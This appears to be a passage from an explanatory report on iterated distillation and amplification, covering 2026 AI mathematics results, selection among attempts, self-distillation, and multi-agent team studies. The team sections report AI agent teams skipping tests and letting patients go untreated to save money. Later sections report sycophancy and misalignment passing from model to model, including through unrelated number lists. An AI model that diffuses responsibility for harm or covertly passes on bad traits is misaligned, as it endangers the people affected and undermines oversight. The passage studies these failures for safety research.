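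| What people contribute | A way of combining subanswers | Problems, checks and sample judgments |

A check on the final answer rewards any reasoning that reaches the correct answer, even reasoning a person would not approve of. It also sets a standard that does not depend on anyone's judgment, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero, so training with it is closer to expert iteration than to IDA. When developers cannot write such a check, they can use a reward model trained on people's judgments. This is closer to the reward-based version of IDA, especially if AI helps people judge.

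### Mathematics in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search through proof strategies.

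The next major result came from amplification on a very large scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, then passed on the most useful findings from each group in new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, all running on one internal model. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the agents working on this problem had sent 2.7 million messages.

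If all 10,000 agents had worked the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours, not far from the 1,111,111 one-hour consultations in the six-level HCH tree described earlier. Unlike in the tree, these agents could talk to one another within their group, and no person combined their answers.

A person was more closely involved in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code.

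These accounts give much more detail about how people used the models than about how they trained them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement says that the model was still in training and that the agents switched to a newer version partway through. It does not give the training signal or say whether the model trained on the agents' work. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, companies like OpenAI began refining their models with reinforcement learning about two years earlier. TechSpot linked the result to a growing effort to train models on tasks with clear pass-fail signals, such as proofs and code.

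Reinforcement learning does not always need a mechanical check. In 2025, OpenAI reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers attributed this to general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof-checking tools.

Hubinger expected imitation of assisted people to be competitive on tasks that mainly involve thinking. The 2026 results are evidence against this in mathematics, because the models that produced them very probably owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning. This evidence is inconclusive because none of these accounts compares the models with one trained by IDA on the same budget. IDA also has the least to offer in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify proofs without human judgment.

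### Selecting among several attempts

IDA can make models more capable only if amplification improves a model by more than is lost when a new model is trained to copy the amplified one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model gains when it makes several attempts and an imperfect selector picks one. The selector used critics, which accept or reject single answers, and comparators, which choose between two.

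The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems and uses hidden tests to score solutions. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, made eight attempts at each problem. The last column gives the score of a perfect selector, which would pick a correct attempt whenever there was one.

| Task | One attempt | Selector's choice | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
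| MATH, harder levels | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| miniF2F-hard (formal proofs) | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% |

The gain on formal proofs could be due to chance (p = 0.064), but the other gains are substantial. The selector's performance depended on having useful information. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues reused the same set of attempts by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, but let the comparator see the surrounding code, the share of problems solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%.

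They also proved that a weak comparator can be enough. Suppose it prefers the good answer to the bad one with probability ½ + σ, and asking it again gives an independent vote. The majority of r votes is then wrong with probability at most

exp(−2rσ²).

285 votes would bring the error below 1% if σ is 0.09, which was the average edge measured when the comparator could see the surrounding code. But extra votes do not help on pairs where the comparator usually prefers the worse answer. In the main experiment, using three votes per pair instead of one raised the score only from 75.5% to 76.2%, and further votes added little.

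Increasing the number of attempts from eight to sixteen also helped little, raising the perfect selector's score from 79.0% to 79.2%. For 89% of the problems that the system failed, none of the attempts were correct.

This limits what repeated distillation could gain from selection. The researchers never changed the model's weights, but if a model learned to reproduce the selected answers perfectly, its success rate in one attempt would rise to 76.4%. Another round of selection could then add little unless training had also helped with problems the model had never solved. Models that taught themselves longer addition did make that kind of progress, because each length prepared them for the next. IDA relies on dividing hard questions into easier ones to make such progress, and selecting among whole attempts does not test this approach.

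Repeated rounds of selection and distillation also weaken a quantilizer-style limit on harm. Picking one of eight attempts in each of three rounds could make an answer up to 512 times as likely as it was before the first round.

### Learning from one's own corrected mistakes

Li and colleagues tested a loop that includes distillation, using the small language models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems:

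1. The student, which is the model in training, answers without an extended period of reasoning.
2. If the answer is wrong, a guidance generator compares it with a reference solution, quotes the first faulty step and writes a hint. Filters remove hints that give away the final answer.
3. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. It sees the hint and runs in its slower "thinking" mode. The student, without seeing the hint, learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token from the faulty step onwards.
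4. The student tries again with the hint. The cycle stops when an answer is right or after three rounds of hints.

The student therefore learns to do unaided what the original model would do with a hint and more thought. In one version, the student's current weights also generated the hints, while a larger model generated them in the other.

On three mathematics competitions, the method averaged up to 3.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative that Li and colleagues trained. Scores on two general tests stayed close to the original model's. Each competition had only 30 problems, so 3.6 points is about three problems out of 90, although the researchers averaged over 12 attempts at each problem.

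The experiment shows that a model can absorb some of the benefit of extra help, but not that it can keep improving itself without outside knowledge. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept only those that matched known answers. The teacher also stayed frozen throughout, unlike the assistants in IDA.

Jha, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-32B*, describe their training as "Distillation and Amplification", but their model learned from a separate teacher, DeepSeek, rather than from an amplified version of itself. In its standard mode, it scored 78.9% on the MATH test, while the model they started from scored 82.3%. It scored 91.8% in a reasoning mode that took a majority vote of 32 answers. The higher score therefore came from amplification, and the model had not learned to match it in a single answer.

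### Teams that behave worse than one model

IDA's safety argument also requires that a team of trustworthy copies be trustworthy itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the comparison across five of Anthropic's Claude models.

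One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget would pay for treating only 14. A program that stayed within budget would miss at least half the cases.

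The teams favoured saving money much more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on its own was therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies would behave.

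Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers mostly kept to their own parts, so teams were less likely to test the finished program or notice that it missed patients. When somebody noticed, the team was less likely to fix the problem. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news job, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

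Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it. A similar arrangement worked best when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals.

These teams resemble Yudkowsky's example of decent people carrying out a harmful program, except that here a member who looked at the whole program could have seen the harm. In IDA, the person at the top already has overall responsibility, which should help. But the safety lead could run and inspect the finished program, whereas IDA is meant for problems too large for anyone to inspect. The person would have to delegate the safety check too, and responsibility could be lost again among the copies that did it.

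The study used only Claude models, and it has other limits. Its two software jobs forced a choice between safety and another goal, and the researchers took the single agent's choice as the standard. The gaps might be smaller in jobs without such a conflict. The researchers also relied on another Claude model to read the transcripts and record who had tested, noticed or fixed what.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with teams of agents that each served a different user, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

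This is weaker evidence about IDA, because its copies all work on one person's question and have no clients of their own. But conflicting interests do not explain all the failures. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams often failed to give urgent patients an appointment in time. In 80% of the failures where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent had all the facts by the end. Three added instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. If such failures are common in amplification, the person's instructions to the copies may matter as much as the copies' abilities. However, the researchers had to find a different remedy for each setting.

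Identical copies can also fail to divide work because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests across services. The groups used the services better when each agent's prompt contained a different number than when all nine prompts contained the same one. The agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, so the improvement came from making their choices less alike.

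### Traits that pass from model to model

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's tendencies grow stronger when each new model trains on its predecessor's output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They gave models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or misalignment, and then trained a chain of successors. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

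When the models learned by imitation, each successor started from the original weights, so the trait could pass to it only through the training text. The trait usually stayed level or faded. It grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of the 270 trials in which models trained on each other's documents. In the chat experiments, Roe and colleagues retrained four of the chains that had shown growth, starting with a new first model, and the growth never recurred. When a trait did grow under imitation, the text usually became less coherent, and in one chain it turned into strings of lucky emojis.

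Preference training, which teaches a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, gave a different result. The researchers treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and kept training the same weights from round to round. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers often remained coherent. Restarting from the original weights in each round removed nearly all of this growth.

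This favours the imitation version of IDA, with a fresh start in each round, over repeated training on ratings. But fading is also a risk, because IDA needs good traits to last. If the first model is trustworthy because of training that its successors do not repeat, they could drift back towards the original model's behaviour. With enough training examples, traits lasted at least 20 rounds, which is more encouraging. The experiments were small, with only 12 test questions per trait. They had no amplification step, so they do not show what would happen to a trait when copies of the model also help to write the next set of answers.

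A trait can also pass between models through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal learning* (2025), which Roe and colleagues cite. In one experiment, a version of GPT-4.1 nano with instructions to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers filtered out everything else. After they trained an ordinary copy of the same model on the lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour also passed through numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it came from different base models.

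The tests measured a preference for owls, which is harmless and easy to detect, so they do not show how readily a complicated hidden goal would pass between models. But IDA usually meets the condition under which the effect was strongest, because the model learns from answers that its own copies helped to produce. Removing every visibly harmful answer might therefore not stop a bad trait from reaching the next model. Answers that people wrote in their own words would carry less of the model's influence, but in IDA the model of the person, H′, writes most of the training answers.
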